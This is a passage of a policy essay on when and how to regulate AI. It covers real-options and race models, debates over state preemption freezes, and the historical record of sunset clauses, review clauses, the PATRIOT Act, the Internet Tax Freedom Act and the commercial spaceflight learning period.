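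Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, views liability more favorably. In his model of two competing technological paths, liability and other measures applied after the fact outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can do well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risks. They think the US approach, which relies heavily on lawsuits and existing law, fits those conditions, while the European Union's bans and supervised tests fit cases where developers and regulators seriously disagree.

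Their result depends on using the regulator's estimate of the risk to measure what is good for society. If developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap will be too low. The scheme also needs a regulator that can withdraw a product after a bad test. In the special case where nobody can reverse a release, they conclude that the regulator should allow products that it expects to do more good than harm and forbid the others. This case probably applies to a model whose weights anyone can download, although developers can still test the model before they publish its weights.

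This scheme is attractive because the restriction ends when evidence arrives, so a legislature doesn't have to guess how many years the learning will take.

### When developers race

None of these models includes a race between developers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Real-options theory usually advises an investor to delay an uncertain and irreversible step. Tan argues that in such a race a possible catastrophe has no effect on that advice, though one might expect it to strengthen the case for delay.

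Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that goes to whoever comes second, and π the chance that the system is safe. If it is not safe, each rival suffers a loss D, whoever deployed it. I is the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that doesn't contain D.

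Suppose the follower gets nothing, the system has an even chance of being safe, I is 10 and D is 100. Each developer will then deploy as soon as the prize is worth 20, although its own expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches 120. If the losses of both rivals are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds 220. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, developers still deploy at 20, but the top of the region rises to 220.

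The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if we assume that when one developer holds back, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of catastrophe. If one developer's restraint could lead the other to hold back too, the size would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

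The assumption of equal safety matters too. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to race, and that reason gets stronger as D grows. By the same formula, a developer that believes it is less safe would become more cautious as D grows.

Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and does not calculate the value of the option to wait, so the volatility of the prize, which is central to real-options theory, doesn't affect either threshold. He therefore does not quite refute the usual advice on its own terms. Tan acknowledges the omission and leaves that calculation to later work.

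The model is more persuasive as a warning against relying on voluntary delay. Tan proposes two legal remedies. One is a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to close the gap completely, which he concedes no developer could pay, but a smaller one would still help. The other is an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, the follower would need to receive about 45 percent of it for the leader to wait as long as society would want. A national law could impose either remedy on domestic companies, but Tan is mainly concerned with the United States and China, and restraining only one side would leave the other free to deploy.

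Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. If he is right, legislators shouldn't count on developers to stop voluntarily after an accident, and any pause would have to be required by law.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The models differ on where evidence comes from, and each could be accurate for different harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes clearer as time passes, while Gans assumes that it becomes clearer as people use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a limited release can reveal enough. In Tan's model, a delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but neither rival will choose to delay.

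A legislature could reasonably restrict a use of AI temporarily if laboratory work is likely to show whether that use is dangerous. If the harm would show up only in the behavior of millions of users, a ban would mostly delay its discovery. It would then make more sense to allow the use, require companies to report what happens, and make sure someone has the power to respond.

Even a legislature that knew which model applied would not know the probabilities to put into it. Gibson and Tang (2025) argue in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, that standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't suit AI rules because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and some possible harms are near-existential. They recommend that policymakers err on the side of caution but treat a regulatory framework as an investment with built-in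 options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. The government would have to monitor how well the rules work and be willing to reopen them.

They also consider break-even analysis, which calculates how likely a harm would have to be for a rule's expected benefits to equal its costs. The AI rule in the earlier two-period example costs 30 per period and averts 100 of damage if the harm is severe, so it breaks even when the chance of severe harm is 30 percent. Legislators who can't agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 30 percent.

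The two methods work well together, because the simple calculation alone leaves out two adjustments. With the unrecoverable cost of 20 from the same example, and a legislature that reliably acts on what it learns, the rule is better than waiting only if the chance of severe harm exceeds about 42 percent. Adding the permanent loss of 30 lowers that threshold to about 33 percent.

### Rinehart and the unused option

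*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is probably the best-known use of this theory to argue against AI legislation. Rinehart objects to the common view that governments should hurry to close the gap between technology and law. He argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can regulate now or wait until they know more. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to cover that loss as well as its direct costs.

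He adds that existing law would still govern AI during a delay. He says the federal government already has over 500 rules, standards and similar documents that bear on AI, and that consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases apply too. This strengthens his argument, because less harm occurs during a delay if existing law prevents some of it.

The argument is sound but incomplete. It doesn't show that waiting is the better choice, because that also depends on how much harm a rule would prevent in the meantime and how easily a legislature could repeal it, and Rinehart says little about either.

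Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Developers hold most of the information needed for detection, so his premises seem to support at least a light duty to report, which would make the rest of the option more valuable.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share this dislike of premature regulation but ask more of governments, which they think must build the capacity to regulate before they need it. They assume that AI might bring changes as large as those of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form its risks and benefits will take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that institutions capable of providing it take years to build. On these assumptions, a government that does nothing until the danger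 is obvious will have no competent way to respond.

They recommend several ways to do so:

- Require developers to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to the government, and protect employees who disclose serious risks.
- Hire more technical experts than current rules require, and pay for government testing of new models.
- Let an agency update key definitions, and write some rules so that they take effect only if a specified event occurs.
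- Help companies protect their models from theft, since a government loses control over a system once a foreign power has copied it.

Their example of an inflexible definition is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much sooner.

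Winter and Bullock describe the burden on companies as negligible. They write that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Because the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers, they want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense.

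That last step seems too quick. A small chance of an enormous benefit would justify almost any spending, so it can't help a government decide which preparations to fund first. Political capital is also scarcer than money, and a government that uses it on hiring reform has less left for other things.

Winter and Bullock take more seriously the worry that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. In a shorter essay for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise officials will never abuse these powers. He argues that companies may also be better off with a capable regulator, because a surge of public anger could otherwise produce clumsy rules. In the longer essay, Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against its opponents.

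The main thing missing from their strategy is a rule for deciding when to use the option. They say that regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but people will disagree about when that has happened. A government could hire all the staff and gather all the information they recommend and still argue about the evidence until it was too late.

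### Restraint and a binding freeze

Rinehart and the proponents of radical optionality could both support restraint, in which a legislature chooses not to regulate this year but remains free to do so next year. A binding freeze removes that freedom from some authorities for a set term. Rinehart does not propose a freeze, and his argument gives it little support, since an authority can't hold in reserve a power that another law has suspended. A June 2025 Cato Institute paper likewise emphasizes the opportunities that would be lost under new state and local AI rules, and urges those governments to adopt "a more restrained regulatory approach".

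Winter and Bullock apply the point to the ten-year freeze on state AI rules that the Senate rejected in 2025. Because Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, they infer that it would probably never repeal a broad freeze early and would be unlikely to follow one with substantial federal rules. They recommend that Congress wait until particular state rules prove burdensome and then override those rules, ideally in the same law that creates a federal replacement.

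This argument has a weakness, which they partly admit. If Congress is too gridlocked to end a bad freeze, it may also be too gridlocked to remove bad state laws one at a time. They reply that Congress usually combines preemption with new federal rules, and that if the federal government won't act, letting states regulate is better than letting nobody regulate.

Defenders of a freeze can reasonably answer that the option worth protecting belongs to the country as a whole. A developer that sells one model nationwide may have to build it to satisfy the strictest state. Once it has done so, it can't recover the money it spent, and Congress has lost the chance to choose a different approach before the industry commits itself. The first large state to act can therefore make the decision for everyone, even if all fifty legislatures remain free to act. Rinehart's view that speculative risks are a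 matter for the federal government is consistent with this argument, and Winter and Bullock agree that frontier models should eventually be mainly a federal responsibility.

The answer is strongest for rules on how companies develop models and much weaker for rules on how a state's own schools, hospitals or police use them. A company can often comply with one state's rules on use without changing its product elsewhere, and differences between states would produce evidence about which rules work.

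The case for a freeze also depends on how likely Congress is to use the option that the freeze protects. Suppose that a harm has a 40 percent chance of being severe, that a timely national rule would then be worth 70, and that Congress would pass one 20 percent of the time. With the states frozen, the expected value of being able to respond is 5.6. Suppose also that, without the freeze, states with half the population would act 60 percent of the time when Congress doesn't, and that their rules would be worth half as much as a national one. The expected value then rises to about 12.3. To be worth imposing, the freeze would have to prevent more than 6.7 in losses from conflicting or premature state rules.

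If Congress were 90 percent likely to act, leaving states free to regulate would add only about 0.8, and a modest saving in compliance costs would justify the freeze. The case for a freeze is therefore strongest when Congress is about to legislate, and a short freeze would be enough then.

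## The record of sunset clauses and mandated reviews

In the two-period example, the value of almost every policy depended on the chance that a legislature acts on what it has learned. Sunset clauses and review clauses are both meant to raise that chance, but only a sunset clause makes the law expire unless the legislature renews it. US states have used sunset clauses on a large scale since 1976, and federal agencies have had standing orders to review many of their rules for almost as long.

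### Why legislators write laws that expire

Temporary laws are older than the United States. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) notes that most colonial legislatures had committees to report on laws due for renewal, and that the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would force Congress to regularly debate the army and vote on it in public.

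Gersen separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. Supporters of a permanent law pass it once, then keep fighting off attempts at repeal. Supporters of a temporary law have to pass it again at each expiry, but opponents have little reason to attack it in between if they can wait. Either kind of law could take more effort overall, though temporary laws with very short terms probably take more than permanent ones. Gersen also expects interest groups to treat a ten-year law as permanent in its early years, so a distant expiry date changes little until it gets close.

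The main benefit of a second vote is that legislators can use what they have learned since the first, though this is mostly a waste unless the first decision was likely to be wrong. Gersen thinks this makes temporary laws especially suitable for new risks, because people often overestimate a danger just after a frightening event. Legislators can respond to public alarm without committing to a policy that might look excessive once the alarm fades. Lobbyists also have more reason to tell the truth when they will need the same legislators again in three years.

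The expiry date can also distort the evidence. If a law offers a temporary tax break, companies may rush to use it before it ends. If it imposes an expensive duty, they may do as little as possible and hope it lapses. Legislators may then renew a tax break whose effect was exaggerated by the rush, or drop a duty that would have worked if companies had expected it to last. Gersen concludes that temporary laws produce better information when the knowledge comes from outside sources, such as scientific research, than when it comes from companies' responses to the law. A sunset is therefore better suited to an AI rule that will be reassessed using laboratory evidence than to one that requires companies to rebuild their products.

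In experimental legislation, a more ambitious version of the same idea, legislators apply a rule to part of a country or population for a fixed time and compare the results with those elsewhere. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) gives the example of raising the speed limit on some highways at weekends and comparing traffic and air quality with those on other roads. By 2018, more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed experiments with regulations.

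Ranchordás supports legislative experiments but finds many of them badly designed. Often nobody can tell whether the new rule caused the results, or whether they would hold elsewhere. Politicians also end experiments early or evaluate them poorly, and presenting a political decision as a scientific experiment can make it look objective. She wants the authorizing law to state the aims, the duration and the criteria for judging success.

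Most temporary laws probably have purposes other than experimentation and better regulation. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes the author's study of Israel's parliament, where temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. Contrary to a common belief, most of the temporary laws he studied expired, but he found that the way they were used cast doubt on their supposed link with experimentation and better regulation. A simpler explanation for their popularity is that opponents accept a law more readily if it will end. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites research on one US Congress suggesting that bills with sunsets are more likely to pass.

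### Fifty years of sunset laws in the states

The modern sunset movement began in Colorado, where the state chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, had struggled to reform state agencies and popularized the idea of giving each one a sunset clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), based on a survey of the adopting states in 1988 and 1989, counts 36 states that had adopted sunset laws by 1982. Legislative staff or state auditors carry out the reviews, usually every four to twelve years.

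| Source | Coverage | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kearney | All sunset states, 1976 to January 1989 | About 325 bodies |
| Baugus and Bose | 505 reviews in 11 states, 2005 to 2014 | 104 (21%) |
| Baugus and Bose, without Ohio | 231 reviews in 10 states | 25 (11%) |
| Texas Sunset Advisory Commission | 603 reviews since 1977 | 42 abolished (7%), 54 more merged or transferred (9%) |

The second and third rows come from *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), a paper for the Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors less regulation. The paper treats Ohio separately because the state reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. The Texas figures come from the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, so they are the state's own account of its program.

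Most terminations came early. Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that states had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982 and about 325 by the start of 1989. If the two surveys counted the same way, states ended five times as many in the first six years as in the next six or seven. The obvious explanation is that the first reviews removed the bodies nobody needed and the others learned how to survive. States also kept creating new bodies. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104.

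Many states gave up sunset reviews. Twelve had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by the time of Kearney's survey. Of the 45 states that answered another survey in 2001, 32 had tried sunset reviews and 16 of those had dropped them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Other counts differ, partly because some include states that only put expiry dates in individual laws. South Carolina's legislature ended its program in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they saved. Kearney found that the states that dropped out mostly had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few staff. The exception was Illinois, which had ended 50 agencies.

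Agencies that undergo sunset review are more likely to be changed than abolished. Baugus and Bose examined what they call a nonscientific sample of 15 reviews from several states. Legislatures abolished two of the boards or statutes, renewed seven with significant changes, renewed five more or less unchanged and postponed one decision. In an earlier Maryland case, reviewers found that the state still needed to regulate electrolysis, a method of hair removal, but had too few practitioners to support a separate board. The legislature replaced the board with a committee under the nursing board. In Texas, legislators have enacted about 80 percent of the Sunset Commission's recommendations to them since 2001.

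Baugus and Bose think the threat of termination explains these changes. A governor runs the state's agencies all year, while most state legislators work part-time and know much less about the agencies. The legislature can cut a department's budget, but that is too drastic a response to a dispute with one small board. A sunset lets it single out the board, whose supporters then have to bargain to save it. Legislatures end just enough bodies to make the threat believable. Texas once let its dental board lapse when the board wouldn't accept a compromise. In 2025 it abolished its lottery commission by declining to pass a renewal bill, although another agency took over the lottery.

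Even in Texas, a sunset review does not always threaten a body's existence. Nine of the 12 bodies in the latest round were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

### Whether sunsets improve government

The evidence that sunset reviews save money is weaker than it looks. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that put Texas's savings at $783.7 million over 27 years, against $28.6 million spent on reviews, but these figures rely on estimates made when the bills passed. The commission's latest estimate, about $135 million in net savings over five years, depends entirely on a projected $147 million from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programs sooner. Jonathan Waller's 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose also cite, compared spending across states and found that sunset states spent slightly less than others,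 but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The largest claimed effect comes from a study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which Quandt summarizes in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Using about 60 years of state data, they associate sunset laws with a 27 percent rise in output per person, or about $9,000, within ten years. That seems too large an effect to come from reviewing licensing boards. The estimate also shrinks considerably when they exclude states without a close match for comparison, and some groups of adopting states show negative effects. Their finding that gains taper off after about five years is more plausible, since it fits the early peak in terminations.

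*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a study of all fifty states, compares sunsets with other kinds of review. It finds that sunset provisions reduce the level of regulation the most, and finds only limited evidence that review by a legislature or an independent agency reduces new rules. This suggests that what happens by default at expiry matters. But less regulation isn't necessarily better regulation, and a sunset that removed useful rules would also count as effective by this measure.

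Expiry dates can also become a formality. Idaho's rules expire every year, but legislators extend them "more or less automatically", according to a researcher quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation.

### The PATRIOT Act: eight extensions and a lapse

Congress gave several surveillance powers an expiry date when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 215 let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, whereas earlier law covered only four kinds of business records. Another section allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones. In 2004 Congress added another temporary power, to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government.

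The powers were due to end on December 31, 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) reports that Congress extended them six times by 2011, once for only about five weeks and once for four years. One extension also tightened the rules, for example by requiring a senior FBI official to approve requests for library records, but the others did little more than change the date.

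In the summer of 2013, journalists revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress was still divided when the powers expired on June 1, 2015. A day later, about two years after the revelations, it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the powers with new limits until December 2019.

The sunset probably helped, because supporters of the powers needed a new law and had to accept limits to get it. But the public had not learned about the bulk collection from six rounds of renewal. A scheduled vote gives legislators a chance to use information but does not guarantee that they have any. A legislature that wants to learn from an AI rule would have to set an expiry date and also require reports on what has happened under the rule.

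After one more short extension, the powers expired again on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate had passed different bills, and the House left town without voting on the Senate's 77-day extension, according to EFF (2020), a digital rights group. EFF expected the lapse to last at least a few weeks, but a year later Congress still had not renewed the powers. They lapsed because the two houses could not agree on the terms, even though many members of both wanted to keep the powers in some form and no review had found them useless.

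After the lapse, investigators could still use the powers for investigations that had begun, or possible offenses that had taken place, before the expiry date. For new cases, they still had the narrower law from before 2001. An AI obligation that expired with no older law to fall back on would leave a larger gap.

Congress has renewed some other temporary federal laws and let others expire. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress let a tax exclusion for group legal services expire in 1992, and the federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years. Gersen found that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm.

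### Reviews that leave the rule in force

A review clause avoids accidental lapses, but it gives officials less reason to act than a sunset clause does. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires US agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small organizations. They must consider whether the rule is still needed and how much technology and economic conditions have changed. But the law lets agencies decide what counts as a significant effect or a substantial number, so an agency can avoid a review by deciding that a rule does not qualify. A rule stays in force even if the agency misses the deadline.

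In *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of regulations between 2001 and 2006. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to further action more often than reviews required by law, which usually led to no change. One reason may be that agencies choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, while a mandatory schedule also covers rules that work well.

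Many reviews also lack the evidence to judge a rule. Joseph Aldy studied the federal government's retrospective reviews in *Learning from Experience* (2014), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. He recommended that agencies plan the later evaluation, including what data they will need, while they are writing the rule. If nobody recorded conditions before an AI rule took effect, reviewers five years later may not be able to tell what the rule changed.

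An agency can miss a review deadline even when the law states it clearly. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years and revise them where appropriate. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. It acted then because an environmental group had sued and a court had ordered it to finish the review. The five-year clause helped by giving the group a deadline to enforce, but the revision still depended on someone outside the government being willing to go to court.

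European legislators also often put review clauses in their laws. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) found that many clauses did not make clear what kind of review they required or when it was due.

Some laws combine a review with a vote. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments relied on sunset clauses to keep emergency restrictions from outlasting the need for them (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether the Act's temporary powers should continue. Members could only accept or reject the powers as a whole, and they accepted them every time. An all-or-nothing vote makes it hard to fix one bad provision, since a legislator who objects to it has to vote against everything else too.

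### Expiry as the penalty for not reviewing

One way to make officials take reviews seriously is to end any rule they fail to review. The US Department of Health and Human Services adopted this approach in January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration. It had about 18,000 regulations and said it had not done enough of the reviews Section 610 requires. Under the new rule, most of its regulations would have expired unless the department assessed them within ten years of issuing them or, for older ones, within five years. Regulations with a significant effect on small organizations would also have needed a full review.

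A group of local governments and nonprofits sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, before it had taken effect, so nobody knows how many regulations would have lapsed. The department would have had to assess most of 18,000 regulations in five years, or thousands each year, on top of its other work. If staff missed a deadline, patients and companies that relied on the regulation would have suffered. An agency could also have ended a regulation it disliked by letting the deadline pass, without having to defend that choice.

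President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy regulations. It told agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, to give existing rules under certain laws an expiry date one year after the change took effect. New rules would generally last no more than five years. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after asking the public about its costs and benefits. Agencies have to amend their regulations to add the expiry dates, and opponents can challenge those amendments in court.

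Under these plans, agencies would decide whether to renew their own rules, whereas under the state laws a legislature decides whether to renew a board that someone else runs. That makes renewal easier than passing a statute, but it removes the independent check that gave the state reviews much of their value.

### Lobbying, uncertainty and empty reviews

Critics of sunsets worry that each renewal invites lobbying. Legislators might threaten to end a useful board just to attract donations from the people who depend on it. Baugus and Bose began their research expecting to find this. They could not measure donations directly, so they looked at whether parties or legislative leaders controlled the reviews, which they thought would make such deals easier. Of the 25 states with enough information, five had review committees that were more partisan than the legislature and four involved its leaders,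 but only one did both. They concluded that such deals surely happen but are unlikely to be the main purpose of sunsets.

That evidence is indirect, and it mostly concerns small licensing boards. AI companies have much more money at stake in a renewal than hairdressers or dentists do. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use renewal bills to expand government, because legislators have to pass those bills to keep an agency alive. Gersen would reply that regular contact makes lobbyists more honest, and a permanent law doesn't end lobbying either. Still, if one side can win by blocking a vote, a sunset gives that side an advantage, and for an AI obligation that side is the companies, which would prefer to have no rule.

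Sunset clauses also create uncertainty. A developer might not hire auditors or redesign its record-keeping for a duty that could disappear in two years. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that legal certainty does not require unchanging laws, and that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society. This reply is stronger if legislators announce the expiry date and the criteria for renewal well in advance. Repeated extensions of a few weeks or months, which Congress sometimes passed for the PATRIOT Act, weaken it because nobody can plan around the next date.

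Renewals also take time. Baugus and Bose estimate that reviewing one board and acting on the result can take several hundred to several thousand hours of work. Over twelve years, a three-year term would require four renewal decisions, counting the one at the end, while a six-year term would require two. The shorter term makes sense only if legislators are likely to learn something useful in each three-year period.

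Critics of review clauses usually object that nothing happens after the review. The record largely supports this for mandatory reviews by agencies, though a review that finds a rule is working can be useful even if nothing changes. Legislators can make reviews harder to ignore, without an automatic expiry, by requiring a public reply to the findings or a vote on the recommendations.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much more often a sunset would have to get the legislature to act. With a 40 percent chance of severe harm, a rule that stays by default was worth 29 if the legislature acted half the time. To be worth as much, a rule that lapses by default would have to raise the chance of action to about 68 percent, or to 75 percent if the extra round of lobbying and legislative work subtracts 2 from its value. The state experience suggests that a real threat of expiry makes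 legislatures and agencies more responsive, but no study shows whether the effect is that large.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

Legislatures choose which laws get a sunset, so differences between temporary and permanent laws may only reflect which kinds legislators prefer to make temporary. Congress tends to put expiry dates on controversial laws such as the PATRIOT Act. These laws would face more attempts at repeal even without a date, so a high lapse rate wouldn't prove that the dates caused them to end. Legislators also renew bad laws that have strong supporters, so a high renewal rate wouldn't prove that the laws worked well.

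The same problem affects comparisons between states. Early research found that sunset laws appealed most to legislatures with few staff and little professional experience. Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies were among the first to adopt sunset laws. Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021), in *Get in line*, study whether part-time legislatures use sunsets to control executive agencies. If sunset states differ from the others in these ways, a difference in spending or growth may have nothing to do with the sunset. States that later abandoned the process were not a random group either, so studying only those that kept it would probably overstate its success.

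Even a count of abolished agencies can overstate the effect of sunset laws, because some of the agencies would have closed without them. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, suspected that sunset laws had removed only trivial regulations that legislators would have repealed anyway.

Random assignment would solve much of this problem, but researchers have mainly been able to use it to study opinions. Underhill and Ayres ran a randomized experiment with 1,639 US adults that compared laws with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, and a sunset tied to an evaluation. Such an experiment can show whether an expiry date makes people more willing to support a law, but not whether the law works better. To find that out, a legislature could set review or expiry dates by lottery for a group of similar, low-risk rules and compare how quickly officials correct the faulty ones.

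## Two earlier freezes with expiry dates: internet taxes and human spaceflight

Congress has put expiry dates on regulatory freezes as well as on obligations. In 1998 it imposed a three-year freeze on new state and local taxes on internet access. In 2004 it barred federal regulators for eight years from writing most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft. Congress has since extended each freeze eight times. It made the tax freeze permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight freeze now runs until January 1, 2028.

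### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The 1998 act had two main parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. It barred new state and local taxes on internet access, so a state could not add sales tax to a customer's monthly bill. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue. The act also barred "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on online commerce. A state could still tax a book sold online, but not at a higher rate than the same book in a shop.

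| Year of law | New expiry date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 1, 2001 | Original freeze |
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Added DSL broadband, excluded internet phone calls, ordered a study |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Ended the exemption for states that had dropped their taxes |
| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
| 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
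| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
| 2016 | Permanent | Ended the remaining exemptions on June 30, 2020 |

The freeze lapsed in November 2003, and Congress did not renew it until the following year. States gained little from the gap, because the 2004 law let them keep taxing DSL (broadband over telephone lines) only if they had done so before the lapse, and then only for a limited time.

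Nobody knows how much revenue the freeze cost. The Congressional Research Service cites one estimate of $6.5 billion a year, but that figure assumes that every state and city would have applied its sales tax to internet access. That is unlikely, since six of the thirteen states exempt from the freeze had dropped their taxes by 2016, and California had passed its own ban in 1999. The seven states that still taxed access collected a total of $563 million a year from it, and they had to stop by 2020.

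The effect on internet use is also uncertain but was probably small. A 6 percent sales tax on a $50 monthly bill would be $3. The Congressional Research Service thinks the lower price probably brought more people online, but it gives no measurement. In a 2013 survey it cites, only about 6 percent of people who did not use the internet gave cost as the reason. Most of the savings went to people who would have paid for access anyway.

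### Evidence or habit

Congress did respond to events in the early renewals. Some states had begun to tax DSL as a telephone service, so in 2004 Congress rewrote the definition of internet access to include it. The same law required the Government Accountability Office to study how the freeze affected state revenues and broadband adoption. The office published two reports in 2006, and the next year Congress extended the freeze for seven years, its longest term.

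The five extensions of 2014 and 2015 changed only the expiry date, and Congress attached them to other bills, mostly spending bills. One lasted 11 days. The Tax Adviser (2015) complained that Congress had "batted the issue" about for almost two decades. Congress then passed the permanent ban as part of a trade bill, with a Senate vote of 75 to 20 (The Tax Adviser, *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes*, 2016). Lake Tahoe News (2016) attributed its passage to a popular feeling that the internet should be free and to Republican opposition to most taxes, although 26 Democrats also voted for it.

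Neither explanation depends on anything Congress had learned since 1998. The economic case for the freeze had, if anything, weakened. When few people are online, each new user makes the network more valuable to everyone else, which can justify a subsidy. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that this benefit shrinks as the network grows. A better argument for a permanent ban is that it spares internet providers from dealing with the thousands of places that can levy their own taxes, but that argument was just as good in 1998, before the 18 years of temporary law.

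The freeze also became harder to reverse over time. After 2007, a state that had tried dropping its tax could not bring it back. Some retailers set up separate online subsidiaries and claimed that the act freed them from collecting sales tax, which gave them a reason to defend the act.

### The learning period for human spaceflight

SpaceShipOne, the first privately built craft to carry a person into space, flew in 2004, and Congress expected paying passengers to follow soon. Congress wanted to hold off on regulating until there had been enough flights to show what rules the industry needed, and guessed that this would take eight years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*.

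The U.S. *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* gave the Department of Transportation the power to protect people aboard spacecraft, but suspended most of that power during what became known as the learning period. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the department, could not write general rules on how companies design or operate spacecraft to keep those people safe. Instead, companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must consent in writing and waive certain legal claims.

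The act did not limit the FAA's power to protect everyone else. The agency has been able to set rules on crew training, medical checks and life support because it considers the crew part of the system that keeps the public safe.

The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* list every change to the date when the FAA may begin proposing general rules.

| Date of law | FAA may propose rules from |
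|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 23, 2012 |
| February 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| September 2015 | April 1, 2016 |
| November 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| December 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

Congress had a good reason for the first few extensions, because hardly anyone had flown. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 51 licensed or permitted missions by May 2025, more than half of them since 2021. Eight years had taught regulators very little because Congress had set the learning period in years, although learning depended on the number of flights. It could have ended the freeze after a set number of passenger flights, with a final date in case that number was never reached. Lack of use would be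 a weaker reason to extend a freeze on AI rules, because people already use AI every day.

### The accident trigger

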